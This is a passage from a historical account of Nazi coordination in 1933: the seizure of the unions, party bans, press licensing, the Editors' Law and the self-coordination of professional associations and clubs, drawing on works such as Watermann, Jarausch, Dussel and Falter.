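| 15–17 April | On 15 April the ADGB welcomed the new 1 May holiday | Hitler approved the plan on 16 April, and Goebbels recorded it in his diary for 17 April |
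| 21–22 April | On 22 April the ADGB's journal published an article welcoming the unification of the Reich | On 21 April Ley sent out the orders |

The dates come mostly from Watermann, who also notes a dispute about the meeting of 13 April. One reading, based on a Nazi account of 1934, is that Leipart's refusal to resign helped Ley's hardliners win Hitler over at the Easter conference three days later. The historian Hans-Gerd Schumann thinks the Nazi leadership had already decided on force. The DHV is a better test of whether the refusal mattered, because its chairman did resign under pressure in early April and it still lost its independence.

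The government made 1 May a paid public holiday, as the labour movement had wanted for decades, and named it the "Day of National Labour". The ADGB (1933) called on its members to support it, describing May Day as a time to foster mutual help, comradeship and *Standesbewusstsein* (pride in one's occupation or estate). This wording replaced the usual language of class struggle and was closer to the Nazis' own. Nearly all the union federations took part in the celebrations, which were held under the swastika (German History in Documents and Images, *Reichspräsident Paul von Hindenburg hält erstmals eine Ansprache zur Maifeier, Berlin*).

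### The occupations of 2 May

Goebbels wrote in his diary that the plan was to hold a huge celebration on 1 May and occupy the union buildings the next day. He expected perhaps a few days of trouble. Watermann also writes that Hitler expected resistance from the free unions.

*Circular by Robert Ley* (1933) ordered SA and SS men to occupy the free unions' headquarters and offices, and the branches of their bank, starting at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 2 May. They were to take the union chairmen, district secretaries and bank branch directors into protective custody, but urge local chairmen and ordinary employees to keep working under an NSBO commissioner.

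The orders also aimed to keep the members calm. The commissioners had to block all union funds until Thursday evening, then guarantee the usual support payments to avoid "a feeling of uneasiness". Workers were meant to believe that the action targeted an outdated system and that their rights were safe. With so many members out of work, stopping the payments might have provoked more anger than arresting the leaders did.

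On 2 May 1933, the Nazis arrested many union officials and tortured or murdered some of them. Franz Josef Furtwängler was among those arrested. Ten days earlier he had written *Reich Unity After Three Hundred Years!*, the journal article listed in the table as Furtwängler (1933). Ley's proclamation, which a newspaper printed as *Bildung der deutschen Arbeitsfront*, opened by celebrating the previous day's holiday. The headlines promised one great unified union, which the ADGB had offered to help create.

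No serious resistance followed. The orders had removed the people who could have called a strike but left the benefits and local staff in place. The neutrality policy must also have contributed, since the unions' leaders had just spent six weeks telling members that they could work with this government.

### The white-collar, liberal and Christian unions

Ley's orders focused on the free unions and left any action against others to the Nazi regional leaders. The Nazis had already gained control of several other unions from within. In March they arrested the deputy chairman of the German Civil Service Federation and installed new leaders. In early April Frick and a state commissioner forced the DHV's chairman, Hans Bechly, to resign, and the union's supervisory board then followed formal procedure in electing a successor. The new chairman soon joined the Nazi Party, removed unwanted colleagues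 and took on sweeping powers.

The GDA is the best-documented case. Watermann disputes the view of many historians that it conformed of its own accord (*Selbstgleichschaltung*, or self-coordination). The GDA had ties to the liberal German State Party, which its chairman, Gustav Schneider, had represented in the Reichstag until July 1932. It had also expelled Nazi members who caused trouble in Dessau and Breslau, although it never banned all Nazis.

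Three days after the March election, the GDA offered the new government its cooperation. On 1 April it declared its unreserved support. On 11 April it sent Hitler a plan to merge all the unions while keeping their right to negotiate wages, and in the middle of the month it announced that Nazi members had joined its supervisory board.

Schneider went on leave around 23 April. On 27 April the union's boards gave his deputy, Max Rössiger, unlimited authority to "coordinate" the organisation, and the next day Rössiger handed the leadership to Max Faltin, an NSBO official. On 29 April a six-man commission under Faltin went to the headquarters and demanded that the whole board resign. Georg Borchardt, a board member, later wrote that the six wore uniforms and revolvers.

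Borchardt wrote this in 1938 while seeking compensation, so he had an interest in showing that his departure was forced. But he was writing to a Nazi authority, which was unlikely to welcome the story. Letters from 1933 also support his account. That June, Maria Hellersberg, the only woman on the board, refused to resign from a related honorary post because nobody would tell her why she had lost her job at the union.

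Watermann also checked when the GDA's local chairmen and chairwomen joined the Nazi Party. By May 1933 only two of the 33 in Berlin had applied. In East Prussia about a quarter of the 65 had, nearly all in April or May. The GDA had far more members in Berlin than in East Prussia, so Watermann gives the Berlin result more weight. Both results are evidence against the idea that Nazis had taken over the union from below before they seized its leadership.

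The evidence shows that Faltin took over by force, but "self-coordination" may still be accurate for the weeks before. When the GDA first offered its cooperation, the Nazis had done little against it. The SA did not search its Munich office until 16 March, and Watermann finds only one leading official whom the authorities pursued after the fire and the election. The board was reacting to the attacks on the free unions and to the election result. Its early concessions did not save it, and they made it easier for the Nazis to present a forced takeover as a friendly one.

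The remaining unions, including the Christian ones, put themselves under NSBO commissioners on 4 May, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Verbot der freien Gewerkschaften*. They had kept their leaders two days longer than the free unions.

### The Labour Front and the Trustees of Labour

On 10 May the Nazis founded the German Labour Front under Ley. It took over the unions' members and property and also admitted employers, because the Nazis denied that workers and employers had opposing interests. It therefore could not act as a union. In July its central office told the member associations to stop dealing with wages and working hours. It later offered cheap holidays and entertainment, and by 1938 it claimed 32 million members.

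A law of 19 May created the Trustees of Labour, officials who replaced the unions and the employers' associations in setting wages and other binding terms of employment contracts. Each trustee covered one of 13 regions and had to follow the national government's instructions and keep the peace between workers and employers. Because the trustees' rulings were binding, strikes were in effect illegal. In practice the trustees usually sided with employers. From 1935 employers also held a "workbook" for each worker, who could not legally take another job without it.

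Ley had promised in his orders of 21 April that the commissioners would guarantee workers' rights. Within a month the government had ended collective bargaining. Hugenberg and Franz Seldte, two of the conservatives who were supposed to restrain Hitler, signed the trustee law that did this.

### From the ban on the Social Democrats to the one-party state

The destruction of the unions deprived the Social Democrats of much of their organisation, and on 10 May prosecutors seized the party's property. Some of its leaders had gone into exile in Prague. Others stayed under Paul Löbe, a former president of the Reichstag, and tried to keep the party legal. On 17 May the Social Democratic deputies who still attended the Reichstag voted for Hitler's declaration on foreign policy. On 19 June Löbe's group disowned the exiles and chose a new leadership without any Jewish members.

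Three days later Frick banned the party as an enemy of the nation and the state, citing the exiles' activities. The ban also stripped the party of its seats in parliament, and the police arrested Löbe himself. Like the ADGB, the party had split over how far to accommodate the government, and its concessions had delayed the ban by a few weeks at most.

The other parties dissolved themselves. The DNVP was first, on 27 June, as Hugenberg was leaving the cabinet. In return, Hitler promised to release its arrested members and let its deputies join the Nazi group in the Reichstag. The State Party followed on 28 June. It had won its five Reichstag seats through a joint list with the Social Democrats, so the ban on that party had left its deputies vulnerable.

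In Bavaria, Himmler's police arrested large numbers of BVP politicians in the last week of June. The party dissolved itself on 4 July, as did the German People's Party, a right-wing liberal party with two seats. The Centre dissolved itself on 5 July. Many of its members were officials who feared for their jobs, and the Vatican was about to conclude a treaty with Hitler that would bar priests from party politics. The Centre was also the last party left apart from the Nazis, so it had no potential allies.

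These dissolutions look more like a cascade than the fall of the states did, because each one left the remaining parties more isolated. But they also had a common cause, since the same police could arrest members of any party under the fire decree. The BVP was therefore coerced into dissolving itself, much as the GDA's board was coerced into its "voluntary" resignation.

The Law against the Founding of New Parties of 14 July had two sections. The first declared the Nazi Party the only political party in Germany, and the second set a penalty of up to three years in prison for maintaining another party or founding a new one. The cabinet could pass it under the Enabling Act, which protected the Reichstag as an institution but not the parties in it. The ballot in the November election had a single list.

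### Could a general strike have stopped Hitler?

The case for a strike is strongest for the days after 30 January, when Hitler's own ministers feared one. The SA men were not yet auxiliary policemen, and the Reichstag fire decree had not been issued. Papen had presented Hitler's appointment to Hindenburg as a way to avoid civil war, so Hindenburg might have reconsidered if a strike had brought the country to a halt. The strike would only have had to convince him and the generals that Hitler could not keep order.

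One argument against a general strike in 1933 is that conditions were less favorable than in 1920. Strikers would not have had the lawful government and its officials on their side, as they had against Kapp. The army was also less likely to stand aside, and employers could have replaced many strikers with unemployed workers.

The workers' parties were also deeply divided. The Communists called a general strike on 30 January, but very few people followed. The best-known exception is Mössingen, a large village in Württemberg, where several hundred people marched from factory to factory on 31 January until the police broke up the protest. The low turnout shows how little the Communists could do alone. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the ADGB had called the strike, since most organised workers followed the ADGB, not the Communists.

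By March the unions had more reason to strike, because the attacks had shown what the Nazis intended. They still had their members' loyalty. The works council elections that spring disappointed the Nazis so much that the government passed a law on 4 April allowing it to replace elected members whom it considered hostile to the state. A strike on 9 March might also have encouraged Held's cabinet in Munich, which was refusing to give way that day.

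But organising a strike was much harder by then. The SA was occupying union offices, and the police could have used the fire decree against the strike's leaders. Hitler could also claim an election victory. A strike in March would almost certainly have failed and left many people dead.

A strike in January would probably have failed too, but this is harder to judge because it depended on Hindenburg. He might have dismissed Hitler, but he might just as easily have signed the emergency decree a month early and sent in the army. The union leaders were saving the strike for an open breach of the constitution. No clear breach came, because the president signed the decree and parliament passed the Enabling Act.

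## Control of the press and the cultural professions

In 1920 Arnold Brecht could pass a call for a general strike to the newspapers. By March 1933, when the unions had the most reason to strike, the police had already closed many of the papers that would have printed such a call.

Police banned the Communist and Social Democratic papers, and the state took their presses. Other publishers stayed in business under daily government instructions and economic pressure, and many later sold to the Nazi Party's publishing house. Journalists and artists needed a licence to work, and officials could refuse or withdraw it.

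### The newspapers of the workers' parties

The Nazi Party had a weak press when Hitler took office. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Press in the Third Reich* puts the party's share at less than three per cent of Germany's 4,700 newspapers and reports that 81 per cent of all papers were locally owned. Dussel's *Die Nazifizierung der deutschen Presse* counts only four Nazi papers among 166 in the south-western state of Baden in 1932, and estimates that papers opposed to the Nazis had at least 60 per cent of the circulation there.

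The decree of 4 February 1933 gave the authorities wider powers to ban newspapers during the election campaign. *Kommunistische Abendzeitung "Die Welt am Abend"*, a museum catalogue entry in the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek, describes an issue from the same day that already reported bans on Communist and Social Democratic papers, so the police probably imposed the first bans under older powers.

The Reichstag fire brought a much larger wave of bans. According to Berndt (2020), in *Der Ullstein-Verlag während des Nationalsozialismus (1933–1945)*, the bans in Prussia covered *Vorwärts*, the main Social Democratic daily, the liberal *Berliner Tageblatt* and the left-wing weekly *Die Weltbühne*. The *Tageblatt* was able to resume publication, but the workers' papers were not. In Baden the authorities closed all seven workers' papers, six Social Democratic and one Communist, before the election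 of 5 March. They had made up 4 per cent of the state's titles and 11 per cent of its circulation.

The losses elsewhere were much larger. The Social Democratic Party (SPD) recorded at a 1946 congress that it had owned 44 newspaper businesses in 1933 in Berlin and what became the Soviet zone. The state seized the printing plants of both the SPD and the Communist Party and often gave them directly to the Nazi Party, which badly needed presses.

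By September 1934, 1,031 newspapers had disappeared since Hitler took office and 3,097 remained, according to German figures in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *More Than 1,000 Papers Suppressed by Nazi Rule* (1934). Together these make about 4,100, well short of 4,700, probably because the larger figure included local editions that differed from the main paper in little but their title. The total also covers liberal papers, and some of the 1,031 must have closed for lack of money.

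### Publishers under instructions and pressure

Hindenburg created the Reich Ministry for Popular Enlightenment and Propaganda on 13 March 1933, with Joseph Goebbels as minister. Two days later Goebbels told journalists that the government's daily press conference would now give them instructions as well as information. He said he did not want "a state of continual bans". SwissEduc's *Nazi Propaganda*, a collection of translated documents, includes his speech and some of the instructions.

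Some of the propaganda ministry's instructions to the press were trivial. In April 1935 it told editors not to print photographs of ministers at dinner in front of rows of bottles. After the pogrom of November 1938, it allowed papers to mention that windows had been broken here and there and that synagogues had gone up in flames, but it wanted no front-page headlines and no photographs yet. Instructions could also change quickly. On 23 May 1938 the ministry told papers to play up any incidents involving Czechs, and on 28 May it told them to play such incidents down.

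Ullstein, a Berlin publishing house owned by a Jewish family, shows how the economic pressure worked. Berndt explains that its worldwide reputation and economic value were reasons not to simply confiscate it. In February the authorities banned its daily *Tempo* for a week, officially for misreporting the stock market. Berndt thinks the real reason was a front-page story about unknown men who had used an axe to cut the cable carrying a Hitler broadcast in Stuttgart. Ullstein complained to the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest ordinary court, and won.

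Most of the pressure on Ullstein in March did not involve an order that the company could challenge in court. Nazis took bundles of its papers off trains and destroyed them. SA men went from house to house in Berlin and pressed subscribers to the *Berliner Morgenpost* to switch to the Nazi Party's daily. On 30 March the city's state commissioner forbade municipal offices to advertise in the "Jewish press". The propaganda ministry also demanded the dismissal of Ullstein's general director and threatened new bans.

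The family gave way and appointed a non-Jewish chairman, Richard Müller, who began removing the firm's Jewish editors. Some of their Christian colleagues sent a delegation to object, and the management answered evasively. Two days later employees marched through the corridors shouting for the Jews to leave. By October about 70 editors, a third of the total, had lost their jobs. In 1934 Goebbels and Max Amann, who ran the party's publishing house, Eher, forced the family to sell the whole company.

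Eher bought many other titles, directly or through other firms. Dussel reproduces widely used national figures, from which the party's share can be worked out:

| Year | Newspapers owned by the Nazi Party | Circulation of the party's newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 94 of 4,703 (2%) | 1.0 of 26.0 million (4%) |
| 1939 | 200 of 2,288 (9%) | 6.1 of 16.0 million (38%) |
| 1944 | 352 of 977 (36%) | 20.7 of 25.1 million (82%) |

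Dussel warns that the 1932 circulation figure is pure speculation, because more than half the newspapers never reported theirs. It could have been as low as 18.6 million, in which case total circulation may hardly have fallen by 1939. The growth of the party's share is much more certain, but it came late. In 1939 the party still did not own most newspapers, although the government controlled them.

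### Radio and the journalists' association

Radio was simpler because Papen's government had brought it fully under state control in 1932. Goebbels took over an existing state service and could replace its managers. As with the Prussian police, a conservative government had taken control before Hitler took office. The new regime enlarged the audience, selling 2.5 million cheap "People's Receivers" by 1937, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Extracts from the Manual of the Reich Chamber of Culture* (1937).

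The journalists' organisation, the Reich Association of the German Press, elected Otto Dietrich, the Nazi Party's press chief, as its chairman on 30 April 1933. No law required this, but the members voted after two months of bans, arrests and dismissals, and many of the journalists most likely to object had already lost their newspapers. The election is therefore not a clear case of self-coordination.

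### The Reich Chamber of Culture

The government tried out compulsory membership in the film industry. A law of July 1933 set up a film chamber, and everyone working in the industry had to belong to it. The chamber could refuse anyone who lacked "the requisite reliability", a phrase that *The Reich Chamber of Film* describes as intentionally vague.

The Reich Chamber of Culture law of 22 September 1933 extended this model to the press, radio, literature, theatre, music and the visual arts. Each field had its own chamber, and Goebbels presided over them all. *The Ambassador in Germany (Dodd) to the Acting Secretary of State* reported that membership was compulsory even for typesetters and music publishers. The composer Richard Strauss headed the music chamber, but the other chambers' presidents were little known outside Nazi circles.

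The word "chamber" sounded reassuring because it recalled Germany's chambers of commerce, which also had compulsory membership but whose members elected the boards. *Licensing and Relegation*, Flick's study of Berlin art dealers, shows how an ordinance of November 1933 made membership of the culture chambers a precondition for practising a profession, in a paragraph ostensibly about deadlines. The September law had treated membership as a consequence of practising. Art dealers, who could previously trade unless the authorities had a reason to stop them, now had to be admitted before they could trade.

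The chambers could reject anyone if facts suggested that he lacked the "reliability and suitability" for his profession. Officials applied this rule selectively. One art dealer with four convictions received a licence and became the chamber's policy officer for Berlin. In September 1935 the Berlin manager admitted that he had found no facts against a dealer named Haas but added, "Nevertheless, I consider H. unreliable as a Non-Aryan". By late summer 1935 the chamber had excluded almost 700 art dealers across Germany.

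For some people, exclusion from a professional chamber came on top of the April purge of public employees. The Jewish Museum Berlin's *The beginning of the end of German Jewry* describes the case of the actor Fritz Ritter. The civil service law barred him from municipal theatres, and the theatre chamber then refused to admit him, which closed the private stages to him too.

### The Editors' Law

The Editors' Law of 4 October 1933, in force from 1 January 1934, made journalism a public task regulated by the state. One clause, translated in Tschentscher's *Law on Editors*, forbade anyone to use the title of editor without legal authority. Editors had to be on a professional register kept by the Reich Association of the German Press. The law turned this association into a public corporation and let the propaganda minister appoint its head, so members could no longer choose their chairman.

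Applicants had to be German citizens, at least 21 years old and professionally trained. They also had to be "of Aryan descent", as did any spouse. The law took its definition from the civil service law, under which a person with one Jewish grandparent counted as non-Aryan.

Section 14 of the *Law on Editors* (1933) obliged editors to keep out of their papers anything that could weaken the Reich at home or abroad, or harm German defence, culture or the economy. Section 20 made them personally liable under professional, criminal and civil law for everything they wrote or accepted. Anyone who worked as an editor without being registered faced up to a year in prison.

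Professional courts dealt with breaches of duty and could warn editors, fine them or strike them off the register. This looked like due process, but section 35 let the minister remove anyone from the register without going to the courts if he thought there were urgent reasons of public good.

The law also protected editors who conformed. A publisher could dismiss an editor over his opinions only if they conflicted with his public duties or the paper's agreed guidelines. Arolsen Archives' *Nazi Germany’s Schriftleitergesetz* compares the editors' new status to that of civil servants and sees this security as one reason why the law met little opposition. It also reports that many hundreds of journalists lost their jobs when the law took effect. Ullstein had already dismissed its 70 editors, and the law then prevented other papers from hiring people like them.

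### Why licensing a person is cheaper than censoring a text

A censor who checks texts before publication has to read all of them, and newspapers cannot wait long for a decision. Even at three issues a week, the 3,097 papers left in 1934 would have produced almost half a million issues a year. A licensing office examines each person once and can then wait for complaints. Applicants also do much of the work by filling in forms about themselves, as civil servants did with the civil service questionnaires. Flick found that the art dealers' form had separate questions about race and religion, and that officials later marked up the answers.

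Licensing also made editors censor themselves. An editor could lose his licence, and with it his career, over one article, whereas a writer whose passage a censor struck out could try again the next day. Editors therefore had good reason to cut anything doubtful, including much that the ministry would have allowed. Vague rules made them more cautious, since they could not know exactly how far they could go.

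Licensing was too slow for the first weeks, when the government wanted to close opposition papers before an election. The ministry also could not use licensing to tell editors what to say about the previous day's events, so it still needed its daily instructions.

Excluding people could also take a lot of work. The Berlin chamber had refused or expelled 326 of the 1,016 art dealers in its area and was still watching them. Some had reopened as bric-a-brac shops or brokers. One dealer in ethnographic objects held out for almost two years because the police could not judge which of his goods required a licence. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Goebbels Boasts Jews Are Purged from Reich Culture* reports that he told the new Reich Culture Senate that not a single Jew was left in German cultural life, which was an exaggeration. Journalists had fewer ways round the rules, since a newspaper is public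 and someone has to answer for each issue.

### The *Frankfurter Zeitung*

The liberal *Frankfurter Zeitung* survived ten years under Hitler. Its Jewish owners had to give up their share in 1934, and its Jewish editors gradually had to leave. The regime tolerated the paper mainly because people abroad read it and its existence suggested that Germany still had a serious independent press.

The remaining editors had some control over tone. They could report an official claim coolly and attribute it to its source, leave out the expected enthusiasm, or write about a tyrant from an earlier century and let readers draw the comparison. They could not print facts that the Propaganda Ministry had forbidden or argue openly against a policy, and they had to carry the same compulsory material as other papers.

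This probably meant a good deal to readers who wanted to know that others shared their doubts. It was almost useless as a check on the government, because it could not expose anything or help anyone organise. The paper's careful prose may even have helped the regime by making the rest of its news more believable abroad. Hitler ordered the paper to close in 1943.

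## How professional and civic associations brought themselves into line

The journalists' association elected a Nazi chairman in April 1933, five months before a law gave the government control of the post. Thousands of other associations, including bar associations, teachers' leagues, choirs and football clubs, changed their leaders or rules that spring. Many historians call this self-coordination.

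Typically, the board first declared its loyalty to the new government. Jewish and left-wing board members then resigned, or their colleagues removed them, and a party member became chairman. Finally, the association merged into a Nazi body for the same occupation. This could take a few weeks or four years.

Some associations dissolved themselves. The Federation of German Women's Associations, the umbrella body of the middle-class women's movement, did so on 15 May 1933. Its former chairwoman Gertrud Bäumer had publicly criticised the Nazis before 1933, but according to Rossol and Ziemann, she now argued that it made no difference to women's place in the state whether the state was parliamentary, democratic or fascist.

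### The lawyers

Germany had 18,036 practising lawyers in 1932, up from 12,297 in 1913 (Ledford, *German Lawyers and the State in the Weimar Republic*, 1995). About 15,000 lawyers belonged to the German Bar Association (DAV), a voluntary body. Every lawyer also had to belong to a regional lawyers' chamber, which supervised professional conduct.

Lawyers felt their profession was overcrowded, and the Depression left fewer clients able to pay. They also resented two measures of the 1920s: their exclusion from the new labour courts and a Prussian trade tax on lawyers. In November 1928 the DAV's delegates still rejected a cap on the number of trainees, by 64 votes to 52. In March 1930 they accepted one by 63 to 52. On 4 December 1932, eight weeks before Hitler took office, they voted by 127 to 19 for a three-year freeze on new lawyers and by 115 to 31 for a fixed limit on numbers after that.

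Tillmann Krach, a historian of Prussia's Jewish lawyers, thinks the bar lost its ability to resist Nazi racial policy at the December meeting. That may be too strong, because the delegates had not voted to exclude anyone by descent, and the DAV's board defended its Jewish members the following March. But the delegates had accepted that qualified people could be kept out of the profession to benefit those already in it, which made it harder to object when the government chose whom to keep out.

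*The Perils of Professionalism* (Jarausch 2012) describes how the DAV fell. In March prominent Jewish and democratic leaders resigned from the boards. On 26 March the executive board still refused to merge with the Nazi lawyers' league, because Jewish members could not join it. The Nazi lawyer Roland Freisler then gave the association an ultimatum, while a Nazi supporter named Voss put pressure on it from inside. Hans Frank, the party's leading lawyer, offered assurances that proved worthless. On 18 May the delegates approved the merger, hoping that the DAV would keep its integrity within a larger organisation, and a new board took over. The DAV dissolved itself on 27 December, and its new masters squandered its considerable assets.

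The board of the lawyers' chamber at Celle, in the Prussian province of Hanover, resisted more openly. On 3 April it refused the justice ministry's demand that it dissolve itself, and it rejected the resignation that its only Jewish member had offered. The chamber's members then met to choose a new board. The bylaws required a closed meeting, but this one was open to the public, and SA men stood at the back of the room. The members elected a board dominated by Nazis.

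The *Law About Bar Admissions* (1933), issued on the same day as the civil service law, gave the authorities until 30 September to strike off lawyers "not of Aryan descent". Its exemptions for long service and the war matched those for civil servants. The authorities could also turn away new "non-Aryan" applicants even if they met every legal requirement. Under section 5, a lawyer who lost his licence could use this as grounds for dismissing staff such as secretaries and clerks.

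Non-Jewish lawyers had far more to gain from a law excluding Jews than members of most other professions. The census, which defined Jews by religion, counted 3,030 Jewish lawyers, or 16 per cent of the total. Under one per cent of teachers and of engineers were Jewish. The law counted by grandparents, which raised all these numbers. The government also favoured non-Jewish lawyers in other ways. In July 1933 it barred people without full legal qualifications from representing clients in court, and it later closed the profession to women. By 1939 the number of lawyers had fallen from about 19,200 to 15,000, partly because the government had removed the exempted Jewish lawyers in 1938.

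The lawyers' congress met in Leipzig in autumn 1933, as the deadline for striking off Jewish lawyers ran out. *Der Deutsche Juristentag 1933* (Schenkel, 2023) treats it as the meeting that set out the principles of the future Nazi legal system. The speakers included Carl Schmitt, one of Germany's best-known constitutional theorists. By the usual account, thousands of lawyers there swore a collective oath to follow Hitler. By then, the lawyers who might have objected had lost their posts in the association, and many had lost their licences.

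### Doctors, industrialists, teachers and engineers

The doctors moved first. By 24 March, two days before the DAV's refusal, Alfons Stauder, chairman of their two national associations, had accepted Gerhard Wagner, leader of the Nazi doctors' league, as commissioner over both. Jewish doctors made up a large share of the profession in the big cities, so other doctors stood to gain practices and hospital posts from their removal, much as other lawyers did from the removal of Jewish colleagues.

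The Reich Association of German Industry, under the steel and arms manufacturer Gustav Krupp von Bohlen und Halbach, also declared its support in late March. Nevertheless, a Nazi economic official, Otto Wagener, came to its offices on 1 April and demanded that it remove its managing director and Jewish board members, and Krupp gave way. In June the association merged with the employers' federation to form a new body, which Krupp led. Industrialists had less reason than lawyers to defend their old association, because they kept their firms and the government was destroying the unions they had bargained with.

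Teachers split by status. The German Teachers' Association had 150,000 members, mostly in primary schools, and the Nazi Teachers' League under Hans Schemm quickly forced it to submit. Secondary teachers, who had university degrees, belonged to the Philologenverband, with about 30,000 members, and did not want to join an organisation dominated by people they regarded as their social inferiors. They pledged to serve the "national rebuilding" and thought that having their own Nazi leadership would save their association. Frick backed them for a while, but the Teachers' League started a rival journal and pressed local members to resign, the education ministry gave no help, and the association dissolved in 1936.

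The Association of German Engineers (VDI), with 28,140 members, used the same method with more success. In the spring of 1933 it put Nazis into its own leadership and fought off a takeover by Gottfried Feder, one of the party's early economic thinkers. It then allied with four other technical organisations and kept its identity until 1937, when Fritz Todt, who was building the motorways, absorbed the technical associations into his Nazi engineers' league.

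| Association | First response in 1933 | End of independence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' national associations | Accepted a Nazi commissioner by 24 March | Spring 1933 |
| Reich Association of German Industry | Declared support in late March | June 1933 |
| German Teachers' Association (primary) | Gave way to the Nazi Teachers' League | 1933 |
| German Bar Association | Refused to merge on 26 March, agreed on 18 May | December 1933 |
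| Philologenverband (secondary teachers) | Pledged support and chose Nazi leaders | 1936 |
| Association of German Engineers | Chose Nazi leaders | 1937 |

Choosing Nazi leaders early may not be the only reason the associations in the last two rows lasted longer. Jarausch attributes the engineers' success partly to the greater freedom of technical and economic work, and the government needed engineers for rearmament. The delay preserved very little that could have restrained the government. The engineers' organisations expelled "undesirable" members on their own initiative, and the secondary teachers conceded political leadership to the Nazi league from the start. Associations that survived in this way kept their journals and meetings but no longer protected all their members.

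### The clubs of Northeim

William Sheridan Allen's *The Nazi Seizure of Power* (1965) studies Northeim, a town near the Harz mountains that he disguised as "Thalburg". Local Nazis took over the mixed choral club, the retail merchants' association, a building club and the rifle societies by giving them new leaders, and some other organisations dissolved. A review in The New York Review of Books stresses how little open terror this took. Nobody received a long prison sentence, and the reviewer describes the resistance as a clique that showed its defiance by singing in the church choir.

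Allen described the result as the "atomisation" of society. People had met in dozens of independent clubs, and they now had fewer places to talk without a Nazi in charge. The reviewer thinks atomisation had limits in a small town, where everybody knew each other. A choir was never much of a check on Hitler, but its members could learn there that others shared their doubts, which they could no longer learn from the newspapers.

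Sports clubs split in much the same way as other associations. The authorities broke up the workers' clubs along with the rest of the labour movement, while many middle-class clubs adapted. On 9 April, fourteen leading football clubs in southern Germany, including Bayern Munich, announced that they would support the government, particularly in removing Jews from sport, although no law required them to.

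### The rush to join the party

Individuals were conforming at the same time. The Nazi Party had about 850,000 members when Hitler became chancellor, according to Falter's *Die „Märzgefallenen“ von 1933* (2013). TheArticle's *Who were the Nazis?* gives 900,000, a figure from Falter's later work. By the middle of 1933 the party had almost 2.5 million members, about one adult in twenty. In Northeim it grew from 100 members at the end of January to 400 in early March and about 1,200 on 1 May, so a fifth of the town's adults had joined in three months.

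On 19 April the party's treasurer ordered a freeze on new members from 1 May, which gave people a deadline for joining. Hitler had long distinguished between supporters, who agreed with the party, and members, who fought for it, and he worried that careerists would dilute the party after victory. It stayed closed to most applicants until 1937.

Falter worked from a large sample of surviving membership cards. They show about 31,000 entries in February, 79,000 in March, 256,000 in April and 1.6 million in May, with nearly all the May entries dated 1 May. The May figure partly reflects paperwork, since the party gave that date to people who had applied earlier and was still issuing cards to Northeim's applicants in 1936. The cards therefore show how many people joined but are a poor guide to the week each person decided to join. The sample implies about two million new members from February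 to May, while The National Interest's *The Truth About Hitler's Army* reports 1.75 million by the end of April, a figure from Falter's later book.

Long-standing party members mocked the newcomers as "March casualties" (*Märzgefallene*), a sarcastic reference to the dead of the 1848 revolution, or as "May violets". The newcomers' median age was 34, compared with 28 for those who had joined between October 1930 and January 1933. The share who were married rose from 45 to 62 per cent, and the share of salaried employees and civil servants from 21 to 30 per cent. More of the newcomers had jobs and families to protect, so they may have joined to advance their careers, as Hitler suspected, or out of fear.

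Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, extracted data from cards covering most of the Nazi Party's roughly 11 million members. They find that membership jumped in 1933 only after the March election, and that it jumped more in places where existing members included doctors, police officers and especially teachers. Respected neighbours may have made membership look acceptable, although teachers and doctors may also have joined early in towns that already leaned towards the Nazis.

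### Fear, careers, belief and the hope of saving something

Career interest is the best-documented motive because people acted on it before Hitler came to power. The German Bar Association (DAV) voted to restrict entry to the profession while the Nazi Party was losing votes and members. In the spring of 1933 the secondary teachers demanded an "immediate regulation of the influx" into their profession. The government met this demand on 25 April with a law that set quotas for students, including one of 1.5 per cent for Jews. The material rewards took longer. The state did not lift its hiring freeze on teachers until 1935, and the Nazi lawyers' organisation was reporting better prospects by 1937.

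But the people with most to gain were outside the associations' leadership. Ledford describes how younger Nazi lawyers who had been far from the bar's centres of power took it over under direction from Berlin, while the traditional leaders let themselves be replaced. Younger lawyers had complained for years that the DAV's leadership was out of touch with their money troubles. Ambition therefore explains the activists' part in the takeover, and perhaps why so few ordinary members defended the old board, but not why established lawyers gave up their own positions.

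The hope of saving the organisation fits the leaders' behaviour better. Jarausch finds this hope in the lawyers' vote of 18 May, the secondary teachers' offer to accept Nazi political leadership and the engineers' reshuffle. They all expected a nationalist government that would respect expertise and perhaps restore the standing professionals had enjoyed under the Kaiser. They were wrong, but their mistake was understandable in March 1933, when few people knew how long Hitler would last or how far he would go.

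Members' beliefs are harder to measure, because an association's public pledge of loyalty is weak evidence of them. Nazi leagues for lawyers, teachers and engineers all existed by 1931, and they attracted more professionals than their left-wing rivals did. But Jarausch regards the true fanatics as a small group and thinks most professionals repeated Nazi slogans cynically or without thinking. Private writing is better evidence where it survives. Luise Solmitz, a trained teacher and housewife in Hamburg who usually voted for the conservative DNVP, hung out the old imperial flag on 31 January 1933. On 8 April she wrote in her diary that she personally felt extremely well under the dictatorship. She became somewhat less positive when the authorities began to take an interest in her husband's Jewish descent.

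Bosshart and colleagues also used a language model to classify the reasons for joining that 580 party members gave in essays written in 1934. National renewal was the most common, at 63 per cent, followed by social belonging at 53 per cent and anti-communism at 49 per cent. Economic hardship and antisemitism were each below 30 per cent. The essays were entries in a prize competition, mostly by early and committed members, so they are weak evidence about the people who joined in April 1933.

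Fear left fewer traces because boards rarely recorded it in their minutes. For the lawyers, there is concrete evidence in Freisler's ultimatum and the SA men in the room at Celle. Allen lists fear as a motive for joining the party in Northeim, alongside ambition, conviction and pressure from employers and wives. Some prominent people, including the district administrator and the editor of the local paper, received something close to an ultimatum. A few joined so that the party would have some decent people in it. After the war many members claimed that the party had forced them to join, but The National Interest reports that Falter found no evidence of this. His finding is compatible with Allen's, since a man whose superior told him to join could still refuse, at some risk to his job.

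### Orders from above or self-coordination

Early post-war accounts usually held that the party leadership had imposed coordination on society. This view fitted the idea of a totalitarian state and suited the many Germans who preferred to remember having had no choice. Later studies of towns, professions and universities found declarations, expulsions and votes that nobody in Berlin had ordered. Jarausch, first writing in 1986, called the professions' pact with Nazism "partly enthusiastic, partly opportunistic, partly acquiescent". Schenkel uses the term "cumulative self-mobilisation" for the legal elite.

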